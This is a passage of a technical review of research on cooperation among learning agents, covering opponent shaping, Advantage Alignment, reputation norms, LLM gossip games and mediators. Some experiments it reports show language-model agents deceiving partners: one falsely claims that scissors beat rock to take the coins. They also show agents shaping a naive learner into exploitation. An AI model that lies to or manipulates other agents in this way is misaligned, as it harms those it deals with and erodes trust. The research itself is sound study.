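LOLA also has practical limits. It needs the partner's weights, or a model of them fitted to the partner's behaviour. It needs second derivatives, and the computation these require grows with the square of the number of weights. It also assumes that the partner is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped.

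### Advantage Alignment: reciprocity inside the update

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) achieves a similar effect without second derivatives. It assumes that the partner maximises its own return and chooses actions with higher Q values more often. An agent can then influence its partner by changing the returns from the partner's actions.

The method works with advantages. An advantage is the difference between the return after a particular pair of actions and the return the player could expect before them. Ordinary policy-gradient learning makes the agent's action at time t more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A¹_t. Advantage Alignment replaces A¹_t with

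A¹_t + βγ A²_t Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) A¹_k

where A²_t is the partner's advantage and β sets the strength of the added term. The sum is the agent's own recent record, with older rounds counting less. If the record is good, the agent reinforces acts that help the partner. If it is bad, the sum is negative and the agent reinforces acts that hurt the partner.

At the start of training in the running example, both agents cooperate half the time and neither reacts to the other. Each expects 1 point per round. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 2 points, an advantage of +1, and cooperating with a defector gives −1, an advantage of −2. Averaged over the partner's two possible moves, cooperating has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1.5 for the partner. Defecting has an advantage of +0.5 for the agent and −1.5 for the partner. We set γ = 0.9 and β = 1 and consider the second round.

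- **After a good first round.** Both cooperated, so the agent's record is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The weight on the partner's advantage is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Cooperating now scores −0.5 + 0.81 × 1.5 = +0.7 and defecting scores −0.7, so the update reinforces cooperation.
- **After a bad first round.** The agent cooperated and the partner defected, so the record is 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8 and the weight is −1.62. Cooperating now scores −0.5 − 1.62 × 1.5 = −2.9 and defecting scores +2.9, so the update reinforces retaliation.

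The same calculation favours cooperation after a round in which only the agent defected (+1.9) and defection after mutual defection (+1.7). The update is therefore towards tit-for-tat in all four situations. Duque and colleagues' trained agents, which could remember the whole game, ended up playing close to tit-for-tat.

Advantage Alignment makes the weight on the partner's advantage depend on how well the agent has done so far. Under a summed reward, that weight would always be 1, and cooperation would score +1 after any history.

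As noted earlier, training removes tit-for-tat. The alignment term pushes against this because the victim of an accidental defection has a negative record. If later training dropped the term and used ordinary advantages, nothing would stop the drift towards unconditional cooperation.

The term also does not guarantee that agents escape defection. Duque and colleagues prove that it vanishes at every Nash equilibrium, a set of policies that are all best responses to one another, and constant mutual defection is one such equilibrium. They present the vanishing term as a strength because the method does not disturb agents that have reached equilibrium.

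### Language models in three social dilemmas

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models, which have absorbed human social norms, avoid learning to defect as naive learners do. It uses three two-player games of ten rounds each.

- **Iterated prisoner's dilemma.** Mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each. A lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0. The prompt labels the actions A and B and never names the game.
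- **Split No-Comm.** The players divide hats, books and balls. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both know all the values. Each proposes how much to keep, and if the proposals exceed the supply, the players share it in proportion to what they asked for.
- **Trust-and-Split.** The players divide ten coins. Each receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the coins are worth 10 each to the winning hand and 1 each to the losing hand. The players exchange one message each before proposing, and see each other's hands afterwards.

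In Trust-and-Split, honest players leave all the coins to the winning hand, so each earns 100 and 0 in turn, or 50 on average. If both always ask for everything, each gets five coins and averages 27.5. A greedy player facing an honest one would average 52.5, and its partner 25. These averages are those of a donation game, plus a constant, in which cooperating takes c = 2.5 from a player and gives b = 25 to its partner. A player who defects therefore gains a tenth of what its partner loses.

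Training on individual rewards still led to greedy play. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in self-play using GRPO, a common method for language models that compares each result with those of similar attempts. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started above the greedy payoff and drifted down to it. In the other games, the Qwen models briefly did better before collapsing, while the Llama and Gemma models started low and went straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents reported their hands honestly and then asked for all the coins. The gradient argument predicts such greedy play, however large the benefit to the other side.

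Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen-2.5-7B agents with Advantage Alignment, in eight runs per game. In Trust-and-Split, they compared these agents with agents trained on individual or summed rewards. Each cell below gives the row agent's average reward per round, followed by its partner's.

| | Individual reward | Summed rewards | Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Individual reward** | 27.5, 27.5 | 50.6, 17.5 | 30.0, 26.2 |
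| **Summed rewards** | 17.5, 50.6 | 49.9, 49.9 | 37.1, 44.9 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | 26.2, 30.0 | 44.9, 37.1 | 41.6, 41.6 |

Agents trained on summed rewards cooperated almost perfectly with each other but had no defence against other agents. Against an Advantage Alignment agent, a greedy agent earned 30.0, an unconditional cooperator 37.1 and another Advantage Alignment agent 41.6. Advantage Alignment agents gave up some joint reward for this protection, and they partly exploited unconditional cooperators. The pattern was the same in Split No-Comm. In self-play, Advantage Alignment agents earned 109.8 each, about 86 per cent of the maximum, and constant defectors earned 82.5. When a constant defector played an Advantage Alignment agent, the defector earned 86.5 and the Advantage Alignment agent 82.0.

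Prompting was a weaker substitute. Qwen followed instructions to play tit-for-tat reasonably well in the prisoner's dilemma, but equivalent instructions did not produce robust cooperation in the two splitting games.

### Training a newcomer against a frozen agent

Testing against fixed opponents gives limited evidence of robustness, because a learner might find a weakness that they miss. Piche and colleagues therefore froze the finished Advantage Alignment agents and trained new agents against them on individual reward in Trust-and-Split. Across eight runs, the new agents learned to cooperate. Naive learners assume that their partner's policy doesn't change, which is true when the partner is frozen. If that partner also reciprocates, cooperating earns the learner the most reward. Sandholm and Crites had earlier seen the same result with Q-learners facing tit-for-tat.

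By contrast, when the frozen partner was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI, the newcomer began to exploit it after about 50 training steps. One of its tricks was to misstate the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore receive the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and spent its reasoning on arithmetic. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, the newcomer began to exploit its partner after about 150 steps. Both partner models ran at low reasoning effort, so the result may not hold at higher effort. Still, it shows that a model's general ability and apparent cooperativeness are poor guides to how it will fare against a partner trained to exploit it.

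The test is also limited because every newcomer that failed to exploit the Advantage Alignment agents was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the same method. A stronger exploiter could still succeed.

### Which parts of the method matter

In basic self-play, an agent plays only against its current self. Piche and colleagues also kept a buffer of past versions of the agent and drew the opponent from it in half the games. To estimate advantages, they played groups of games with the same random events, such as the same hands, and compared each game's return with the average of the others in its group. This largely cancels out luck in the deal. The table shows average rewards when they removed one component at a time, with three runs for each.

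| | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full method** | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| **No buffer of past agents** | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| **No comparison within groups** | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| **No alignment term (β = 0)** | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

The alignment term was the only one necessary in every case. Without it, agents became greedy in every run, even with the buffer. Past copies of a naive learner evidently do not react in the ways that make cooperation rewarding.

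The buffer probably helped in Split No-Comm, where all three runs without it ended at the greedy level, compared with two of the eight runs with the full method. At a failure rate of two in eight, three runs would all fail less than 2 per cent of the time. Comparison within groups mattered most in Trust-and-Split, where private hands and free-form messages make returns noisy.

The strength of the alignment term, β, needs careful tuning. If β is too small, training behaves like naive learning. If it is too large, agents can raise the alignment term by doing badly themselves, because an agent's negative record multiplied by its partner's negative advantage is positive. Piche and colleagues chose the smallest value that reliably avoided greed, which was 0.5, 1 and 2 in the three games.

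Even so, they report that two of eight runs converged to greedy play. By game, one run in the prisoner's dilemma was unstable, and two runs in each splitting game ended at the payoff of constant defection. In the failed runs, the probabilities the model assigned to its text during play stopped matching those used in training. The updates became unreliable, and the language deteriorated until the agents often broke the required format. At least some of the lost cooperation therefore came from a numerical fault rather than incentives.

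Piche and colleagues also trained Olmo3 7B Instruct with Advantage Alignment on Trust-and-Split, using the settings they had chosen for Qwen. All three runs diverged, and after roughly 400 steps the outputs became far more random, then malformed. The researchers did not tune the settings for Olmo, so the failure does not show that the method cannot work with that model. But the evidence for cooperation under Advantage Alignment in language models comes from only one model family, compared with three for greed under naive training.

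### Shaping as exploitation

An agent that can steer its partner's learning will not necessarily steer it towards mutual benefit. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, demonstrated this with ShapeLLM. Two copies of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model play five games of 20 rounds. The naive learner updates after every game, while the shaper updates only after all five, on its total reward. The shaper's prompt includes a running count of past outcomes, so it can track changes in the partner's behaviour.

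In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners ended in mutual defection and earned 1.00 point per round each. When a shaper played a naive learner, the shaper earned 3.96 and its partner earned 0.10, even though the shaper had no access to the partner's weights or learning rule. The shaper cooperated often at first, cut back sharply, and held steady while its partner kept cooperating. It then slowly reduced its cooperation until it was earning nearly all the points. An ordinary learner given a similar summary of past play did not exploit its partner this way, so the shaper's longer training horizon was essential.

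The naive learner could have earned more by defecting in every round, so its final policy was not a best response to the shaper's. A plausible explanation is that by then the naive learner cooperated with near certainty, so it rarely tried defection and had little chance to learn that defecting would earn more.

Shaping also produced cooperation when Garcia Segura and colleagues altered the shaper's reward so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest reward, leaving the partner's reward unchanged. All runs reached mutual cooperation, and the naive learner's reward rose from 1.00 to 2.86. In Stag Hunt, where the shaper needed no special reward, both agents received 3.96, compared with 1.30 for two naive learners. The experiments covered one small model choosing single-word actions in two-by-two games, but they illustrate the risk that a partner could train a deployed model into a losing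 habit by playing with it, if the model keeps learning from its interactions.

### From mutual extortion to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues found that this exploitation can lead to cooperation. They start from extortion, a kind of strategy in which a player makes cooperation its partner's most profitable reply while keeping the larger share of the gains.

In the running example, suppose an extortioner cooperates 60 per cent of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. A partner that always cooperates earns 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8 per round, while one that always defects earns 0. A partner that learns from reward will therefore come to cooperate. The extortioner then earns 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 per round, more than the 2 it would earn from mutual cooperation.

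When two such extortioners meet, each faces a partner whose probability of cooperating is 0.6 higher after cooperation than after defection. This is well above the one third at which cooperating starts to raise an agent's own return, so both agents' updates favour more cooperation. By trying to exploit each other, the agents come to react to each other's moves, which random initial policies do not do.

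On this account, training needs two kinds of partner. Naive learners give an agent a reason to learn extortion instead of settling into defection, and other shapers then turn extortion into cooperation. A tournament in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with this. After training against naive learners, two established shaping algorithms, M-FOS and SHAPER, earned 3.5 to 3.9 per round against naive learners in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, but only about 1.4 against each other. Mutual defection earns 1 per round and mutual cooperation earns 3. When training instead included a growing share of games between M-FOS learners, two of them earned 2.99 each.

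### A mixed pool in place of a special learning rule

Weis and colleagues asked whether ordinary reinforcement learning could start the same process if the agents played with varied enough partners. The agents played a 100-round iterated prisoner's dilemma with donation-game payoffs (b = 2, c = 1). They were small recurrent networks whose memory could span the whole game.

Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random. A fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learner was not told which kind of partner it faced.

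Weis and colleagues trained agents with A2C, a standard actor–critic algorithm, and with a method they call Predictive Policy Improvement. The second method trains a network to predict the course of a game and then favours the actions that lead to higher predicted rewards. With both methods, the learners came to cooperate with one another. To find out why, Weis and colleagues reproduced the process in stages.

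1. **Adaptation within a game.** They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. Most such partners react too weakly to make cooperation worthwhile. If a partner reacted only to the agent's last move, with both probabilities drawn uniformly, cooperation would pay in about one case in eight. The agent therefore has to work out what its partner is doing. It learned to do so within a few rounds and then play the best response. Its weights stayed fixed during a game, so the adaptation came from its memory of play, as when a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt.
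2. **Extortion.** This agent, once frozen, was the one that a newcomer learned to exploit in the test described earlier. It was vulnerable because an agent that adapts within a game behaves like a fast naive learner.
3. **Mutual extortion.** They took two extortioners and trained them against each other. Within each game, each pushed the other to cooperate more. The weight updates then reinforced this, and cooperation grew from one game to the next.

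These effects occur together in the mixed pool. The fixed strategies keep the agents adaptive, adaptive agents can be extorted, and learners that extort each other end up cooperating. The same network learns quickly within a game and slowly through updates to its weights, two roles that Meulemans and colleagues had assigned to different agents.

Two ablations test this explanation. In one, Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies, so learners met only learners. In the other, they kept the pool but told each agent at the start of the game which fixed strategy it faced, or that its partner was a learner. The agents ended in mutual defection in both ablations, whichever of the two learning methods they used.

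The second ablation is more informative because the partners were as diverse as before. An agent that knows its partner's strategy does not need to infer it from play. It can learn one response for each fixed strategy and a separate one for learners, so its games with learners resemble ordinary naive training. Diversity seems to help only if agents have to work out what kind of partner they have. A developer who put identifying labels on the agents in a training population could remove the cooperation without changing any reward or partner.

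The first ablation is harder to interpret for the predictive method, because removing the pool also changed the method's initial pretraining from the usual games between random strategies to random moves. A2C had no such pretraining and gave the same result, so the pool itself probably made the difference.

The stability of this cooperation is less certain. When Weis and colleagues trained two A2C extortioners only against each other, they moved towards cooperation at first, but some runs later fell back into defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Agents may also need continued contact with fixed strategies to stay adaptive. The demonstration of extortion used an agent from the first stage, so it does not show how the finished cooperators would do against a dedicated exploiter.

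### Do the results extend to larger games?

The iterated prisoner's dilemma is an unusually convenient setting because an agent has only two actions, sees at once what its partner did, and can retaliate in the next round. In larger games, cooperation and defection are long sequences of actions, and an agent may have trouble telling them apart.

In the Coin Game, a slightly more complex setting, two agents collect coins on a small grid. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but its partner loses 2 points if the coin is the partner's colour. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, about 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour. That share fell to about 60 per cent when the agents had to infer their partner's policy from its behaviour. Collecting coins indiscriminately would give 50 per cent.

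For their own method, Lee and colleagues used meta-learning to discover an update rule that maximises an agent's return over its whole training life. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, an agent using the rule got a naive learner to cooperate 93 per cent of the time while cooperating only 16 per cent of the time itself. Two agents using the rule cooperated with each other, which is less surprising given that both agents in self-play received credit for their average payoff during meta-training. In the Coin Game, the discovered rule reduced to ordinary policy-gradient learning and did no shaping. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the form they allowed the rule to take there, which could only rescale an ordinary update.

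*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of the alignment formula for more than two players, which multiplies the sum of the partners' advantages by a record of the agent's own past results. That record does not show who caused a bad result. If one partner defects, the update reinforces acts that hurt every partner, including those who cooperated. Two-player reciprocity then becomes collective punishment unless the agent's policy learns to tell its partners apart.

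Duque and colleagues nevertheless obtained good results with seven agents in Commons Harvest, a game in which apples stop growing back where agents have picked a patch bare. Five copies of their agent played alongside two exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a trained exploiter scores 1, the copies averaged 1.63, and the best alternative scored 0.94. However, Duque and colleagues followed the rules of an earlier contest and reported the best of ten training runs, so the score shows that the method can teach agents restraint in a complex game, but not how often it does.

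Shaping can also work against cooperation in other kinds of dilemma. In *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning*, Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2026) simulated 200,000 agents learning simultaneously from random pairwise meetings. LOLA learners promoted cooperation in Stag Hunt but delayed it in Hawk-Dove, where the worst outcome is for both players to be aggressive. LOLA's extra term accounts for both findings. In a one-shot game, its sign depends on R − S − T + P, in Leibo and colleagues' payoff notation. This quantity is zero in the donation game and positive in Stag Hunt, where hunting stag makes stag more attractive to the partner. It is negative in Hawk-Dove because the partner learns to give way to aggression, so an agent that anticipates this learning has an extra reason to be aggressive.

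Even in the simplest game, the iterated prisoner's dilemma, Lee and colleagues could not reproduce Advantage Alignment's published result in any of six runs. They also could not reproduce the mixed-pool training of Meulemans and colleagues. Neither team had released code for those experiments, so Lee and colleagues had to rebuild both methods, and their reconstructions may be at fault. The language-model experiments of Piche and colleagues support Advantage Alignment, although several of the method's inventors took part in them.

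In larger games, the main difficulty with mixed pools is finding the right partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, five probabilities define any strategy that remembers one round, so choosing them at random produces some partners that reciprocate strongly. In a game like Commons Harvest, random policies would mostly wander about, and an agent would gain nothing by working out how they respond to it. Developers would have to build or train partners that react in different ways.

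Weis and colleagues suggest that language models suit this approach because they already adapt to what is in their context and have trained on many kinds of behaviour. These abilities were not enough by themselves in Piche and colleagues' experiments, where language models became greedy under naive self-play even when half their opponents came from a buffer of past agents. Those past agents were all earlier versions of the same models as they became greedy, so a pool of unfamiliar agents that reciprocate in different ways would be a fairer test of whether partner diversity can keep language models cooperative without an alignment term.

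## Reputation: when observers carry the consequences

In a large population, two agents may meet only once, so the victim of a defection cannot retaliate. Cooperation can still be worthwhile if the defector's later partners learn what it did. Game theorists call this indirect reciprocity.

With reputation, an agent's act towards its partner affects its own reward through third parties. An observer judges the act by a reputation norm, a rule that assigns the agent a good or bad standing based on what it did and to whom. The agent's next partner learns that standing and decides whether to cooperate, and the agent's reward changes only after that decision. For cooperation to last, training must also preserve agents' habit of treating partners in good standing differently from those in bad standing.

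### What a good reputation is worth

Geng and colleagues analyse a model in which random pairs of agents play the donation game. Each agent sees its partner's reputation with probability q and otherwise assumes the reputation is good. Under the simplest norm, image scoring, cooperating earns a good reputation and defecting earns a bad one. An agent using the matching strategy, called the discriminator, defects when it sees that its partner has a bad reputation and cooperates otherwise.

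Suppose that everyone discriminates and has a good reputation, and one agent defects. It saves c at once. In the next round its new partner sees the bad reputation with probability q and withholds b. The agent itself cooperates in that round, which restores its reputation, so nothing changes from then on. Cooperation therefore has the higher return when

γqb > c, or γq > c/b.

In the running example with γ = 0.9, q must exceed 0.37 to deter defection. If partners see an agent's reputation half the time, an agent that defects gains 1 now and loses an expected 1.35 in the next round. If they see it 30% of the time, the expected loss is only 0.81, so the agent does better by defecting. When q is 1, the threshold for γ is one third, the same as for Grim Trigger, so a stranger who always knows an agent's record deters it from defecting as well as an old partner would.

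This result depends on the strong assumption that agents in this version of the model must defect against bad partners, so Geng and colleagues apply their stability criterion only to encounters with good ones. If agents could choose, cooperating with a bad partner would also cost c and, under image scoring, earn a good reputation worth γqb. The incentive to cooperate would be the same whatever the partner's reputation, which is the flaw that makes tit-for-tat unstable. Whenever γqb exceeds c, agents free to choose would learn to cooperate with everyone, and a bad reputation would then have no consequences.

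### Justified refusals and the "leading eight"

Image scoring ignores whom the agent acted towards, so an agent that refuses to help a known defector gets the same bad reputation as one that exploits a cooperator. Other norms take the partner's reputation into account. The four norms below all assign a good reputation for cooperating with a good partner and a bad reputation for defecting against one. They differ in the reputation an agent earns for how it treats a bad partner.

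| Norm | Cooperates with a bad partner | Defects against a bad partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | Good | Bad |
| **Simple standing** | Good | Good |
| **Stern judging** | Bad | Good |
| **Shunning** | Bad | Bad |

Simple standing and stern judging belong to the "leading eight", a set of norms that Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified as able to maintain cooperation when each is paired with its matching strategy. All eight reward cooperation with good partners and penalise defection against them, whatever the actor's own standing. They also let a good agent keep its reputation when it defects against a bad partner. They differ in how they judge a good agent that cooperates with a bad partner, and a bad agent that either cooperates with or defects against a bad partner. Each of these three cases can count as good or bad, which gives eight norms.

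The rule on justified refusals gives agents the missing incentive to punish. In the running example, a good agent that meets a bad partner saves 1 by defecting and keeps its reputation. If it cooperates, it loses that 1, and under stern judging it also loses 2.7 in discounted help from its next partner, so training reinforces punishment too. Geng and colleagues find that each of the eight strategies is stable under its norm if γ > c/b and agents nearly always see reputations. In their simulations, Q-learners that began by always defecting could learn each of the eight.

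### Learning what the labels mean

Earlier experiments had much less success. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) tested ten Q-learners with public reputations, which a central observer assigned by stern judging with one error in a thousand. The agents met at random 200 times per episode for 10,000 episodes, with a discount factor of 0.99. At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5, they did hardly better than under a useless norm that labelled everyone bad. Even at a ratio of 10, cooperation reached about 40 per cent. Models in which agents copy their more successful peers predict 70 to 75 per cent under stern judging at a ratio of 5.

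The norm makes cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too. As in the repeated game, untrained agents respond at random, so a good label at first brings an agent almost no extra cooperation. Agents therefore learn to defect before enough of them base their choices on their partners' labels.

The results may also differ partly because of what the agents observed. Anastassacos and colleagues describe a learner's state as its opponent's reputation. If the state contained nothing else, an agent using Q-learning could not easily link later losses to its own bad reputation, because its estimate for the next situation would be the same whatever its reputation was. In Geng and colleagues' model, agents also see their own reputation.

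Agents that do respond to reputations must also settle on one convention for which label means "good", because the reward doesn't specify it. If the labels are 1 and 0, stern judging gives label 1 to an agent that cooperates with holders of 1 and defects against holders of 0. An agent that follows the opposite rule, cooperating only with holders of 0, always receives label 0. A population cooperates fully if all its agents follow the same rule, whichever it is. If half follow each rule, agents cooperate only with those who share their rule, so about half of all encounters fail.

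Anastassacos and colleagues tried to help with introspective rewards. Each agent received a weighted average of its actual payoff and the payoff its policy would earn against a copy of itself. Cooperating with a copy earns b − c, so if that part has weight w, cooperation changes the reward by

−(1 − w)c + w(b − c) = wb − c.

At a ratio of 5, this is positive once w exceeds 0.2. Cooperation rose to at most 75 per cent, even though nearly 90 per cent of the learned strategies depended on reputation. The agents were sometimes divided between the two conventions. Introspection could not bring them to the same convention, because an agent cooperates with its own copy under either one.

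Adding agents that always followed the first convention brought cooperation to at least 90 per cent. With introspective rewards, making 5 per cent of the population such agents was enough, compared with about 20 per cent without those rewards.

The task became harder still when agents also had to learn the norm. A randomly chosen third party judged each encounter and received no reward for judging well. Even when half the agents were fixed, the learners cooperated only 30 per cent of the time. Introspective rewards raised this to 80 per cent, and the agents then settled on image scoring in about three quarters of cases. Image scoring alone gives a learner no reason to refuse bad partners, so this cooperation may well have depended on the fixed agents and the added reward.

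### Tracing rewards through other agents

Even when a good reputation leads to higher reward, a learner may not discover this. An observer's judgement, a random meeting and a stranger's decision come between its act and the resulting reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning has to find the connection by correlating many noisy acts with later rewards.

*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) calculates the connection instead. In its version of the donation game, an agent gives any amount between 0 and 1, and the recipient then publicly rates the gift on the same scale. Learning has three steps.

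1. The learner watches how the other agents give and rate, and fits a model of each agent's behaviour.
2. It freezes these models and replays recorded sequences of meetings, with the models standing in for the other agents.
3. It differentiates its total reward through the whole chain, from its own gift to the rating, and from the rating to what later partners give.

For a single chain, the gradient for the size of the gift is

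−c + b × (rise in rating per unit given) × (rise in the next partner's gift per unit of rating).

If both rises are 0.7 in the running example, the gradient is −1 + 3 × 0.49 = +0.47, so the agent learns to give more. This is the earlier condition b·ρ > c, with ρ = 0.49 because the reaction now passes through an observer. The full calculation also includes longer chains. It trains the agent's ratings too, because they affect how others treat the agents it rates, which in turn affects its own future income. Unlike LOLA, the method takes the other agents' policies as given and is not designed to change what they learn.

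In the hardest test, the learner had to choose both gifts and ratings. It faced one agent that always defected and another whose generosity rose with its own and its partner's reputation. The learner earned about 99 per cent of the full-cooperation benchmark, as much as when it had access to the other agents' true policies. Four comparison algorithms all ended with policies that ignored reputation. When each pair could meet only once, so that reputation was the only link between encounters, the learner's score fell to 79 per cent. The learner still adjusted its gifts to reputations but rated everyone alike.

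The experiments train one learner in a fixed population, so they test whether it can find the best response to agents that already use reputations, not whether several such learners would keep one another cooperative. The best response may not be fully cooperative. In a prisoner's dilemma against two stern judges, the learner also exploited partners in good standing.

### Paying agents for their reputation

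A simpler solution is to add reputation to the reward. In *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026), 15 deep Q-learners play a prisoner's dilemma in randomly redrawn groups of five. Each agent's reward is its game payoff plus its reputation, a number between −1 and 1. These agents cooperated in about 95 per cent of rounds, whereas agents without reputations consistently defected.

Defecting gains only 1 in this game, while the difference between the worst and the best reputation is worth 2 per round. The bonus could therefore sustain cooperation even if no agent treated a partner differently because of its reputation. Without the bonus, cooperation would last only if the partners' reactions were strong enough by themselves.

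*Emergence of cooperation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links reputation to reward in another way. Its Q-learners are arranged on a grid, and the better the reputations around an agent, the more its reward depends on its neighbours' payoffs instead of its own. Cooperation improves reputations, which makes rewards depend more on neighbours' payoffs, and this favours further cooperation. The same process can run in reverse. Populations cooperated fully when the temptation to defect was weak and defected fully when it was strong. In a narrow range between, identical settings led to either widespread cooperation or complete defection, depending on the random starting state.

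### Choosing partners

Agents can also use observers' information to choose whom to play with. Wu lists partner selection among the established ways of giving learners a reason to cooperate. Partner selection avoids the main weakness of image scoring because the agent's own reward trains it to discriminate. An agent that picks a cooperator over a defector receives 3 instead of 0. Passing over a candidate is not a defection, so no norm has to excuse it.

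An agent that is passed over for a round loses b − c, somewhat less than under a reputation norm, because it also saves the cost of cooperating. If a defection leads to one missed round with probability p, cooperating is the better choice when γp(b − c) > c. In the running example, p must exceed 0.56, compared with 0.37 for q. Longer exclusion would lower this threshold. The threat of exclusion also works only if better partners are available. Once everyone cooperates, choosing partners carefully brings no extra reward, so training no longer maintains that behavior.

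Exclusion can also be harsh. Wu trained ten agents in a version of Harvest, the apple-picking game described earlier, where agents can temporarily remove one another with a beam. The average harvest fell to about 50 apples per agent without reputations, as the agents stripped the field, but exceeded 110 with them. When agents shared their opinions with the whole population, they aimed the beam at badly regarded agents most consistently and harvested the most, but the harvest was less evenly distributed. Wu suggests that an agent with a bad reputation became a target for everyone and had trouble recovering. Sharing opinions only with nearby agents kept most of the gains without this inequality. These agents also received the reputation bonus, so the results do not isolate the effect of exclusion.

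### When observers disagree

Most of these systems have relied on a single public reputation for each agent. If observers instead form private opinions, they may disagree about who is good, and the norms that punish most precisely are then the most fragile.

When a discriminating agent and an observer disagree about the agent's partner, the agent always gets a bad mark under stern judging. If the agent thinks the partner is good and cooperates, the observer sees it help a bad agent. If it thinks the partner is bad and defects, the observer sees it mistreat a good one. Anyone who judged the act differently now disagrees with the observer about the agent too, so a single mistake can spread. Under simple standing, only the second case leads to a bad mark. Under image scoring, observers judge only the act, so they reach the same verdict whatever they think of the partner.

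In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) tested which norms language models apply by giving 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of one person helping another or refusing to. Each description included the recipient's reputation, and the model had to call the other person "good" or "bad". With one exception, the models generally approved of helping good recipients and disapproved of refusing them. They disagreed about how to judge helping or refusing bad recipients. Most fell between image scoring and simple standing, with newer and larger models usually closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

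Pires and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 agents that adopted these verdicts. The agents could always cooperate, always defect or discriminate, and tended to imitate strategies that earned more. With public reputations and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5, agents cooperated in about 96 per cent of encounters under stern judging, 75 per cent under simple standing, 51 per cent under image scoring and 24 per cent under shunning. Llama's norm accordingly produced the most cooperation of those extracted from the models, but it produced almost none when reputations were private. The norm of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was close to image scoring, produced only moderate cooperation with public reputations but much more than Llama's with private ones.

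Small inconsistencies in judgement also mattered. GPT-4o's norm looked close to simple standing, but the model sometimes approved of refusing a good recipient, and cooperation under its norm was low. Nearly all models' verdicts varied with the gender and cultural background that people's names suggested, and even more with the situation described. When Pires and colleagues told models to maximise cooperation, the verdicts moved towards image scoring, which helps cooperation where reputations are private but sustains much less of it than stern judging where they are public.

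These models are old, and the simulated agents learned by imitation instead of from their own rewards. Image scoring did comparatively well partly because the agents could choose only among three complete strategies. Learners that could choose each action separately would still have the incentive to stop punishing.

### Gossip among language models

Language models have an advantage over Q-learners because they already share a vocabulary of praise and blame. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps in a donation game where no pair meets twice. After each encounter, the recipient could broadcast a comment on the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. The models were told to maximise their own long-term payoff, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

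All four models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models always defected without gossip, but cooperated between 69 and 100 per cent of the time with it. They mostly stopped cooperating when the game had a known final round, as backward reasoning predicts, though some chat models still cooperated. The agents also helped a persistent defector less as reports about it accumulated. Most models still earned more than a pair of attackers that always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism.

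When Zhu and colleagues replaced the comments with a 1 or 0 and did not say which was positive, cooperation dropped sharply. Even with a stated convention, several models did worse than with free text. The models evidently faced the same coordination problem as the Q-learners, and ordinary language had largely solved it. The models' weights never changed, so the experiment shows how trained models respond to incentives, but not whether further training would preserve the gossip or the responses to it.

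### Reputation compared with mediators and contracts

Reputation did much worse in CoopEval, a benchmark in which Tewolde and colleagues compared repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts as ways of supporting cooperation. Mediators and contracts can work even in a single encounter between strangers.

A mediator is a third party that can act for players who delegate their decision to it. In the donation game, it could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If the partner delegates, a player earns 2 by delegating too, but 0 by defecting independently, because the mediator then defects for the partner. If the partner doesn't delegate, delegating earns the same as defecting. A player therefore never does worse by delegating than by defecting.

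A contract makes payments between the players depend on their actions. Suppose a player who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating against a defector earns −1 + 2 = 1, more than the 0 from defecting. Cooperating is therefore now better whatever the partner does.

Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models in four social dilemmas and told them to maximise their own points. The models proposed mediators and contracts and voted on them. In the repetition and reputation games, another round followed with probability 0.8, and agents saw up to three rounds of history. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is universal cooperation. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

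| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After better-earning models spread |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Reputation: partner's record** | 0.32 | Not run |
| **Reputation: also the records of past partners** | 0.23 | Not run |
| **Mediators** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

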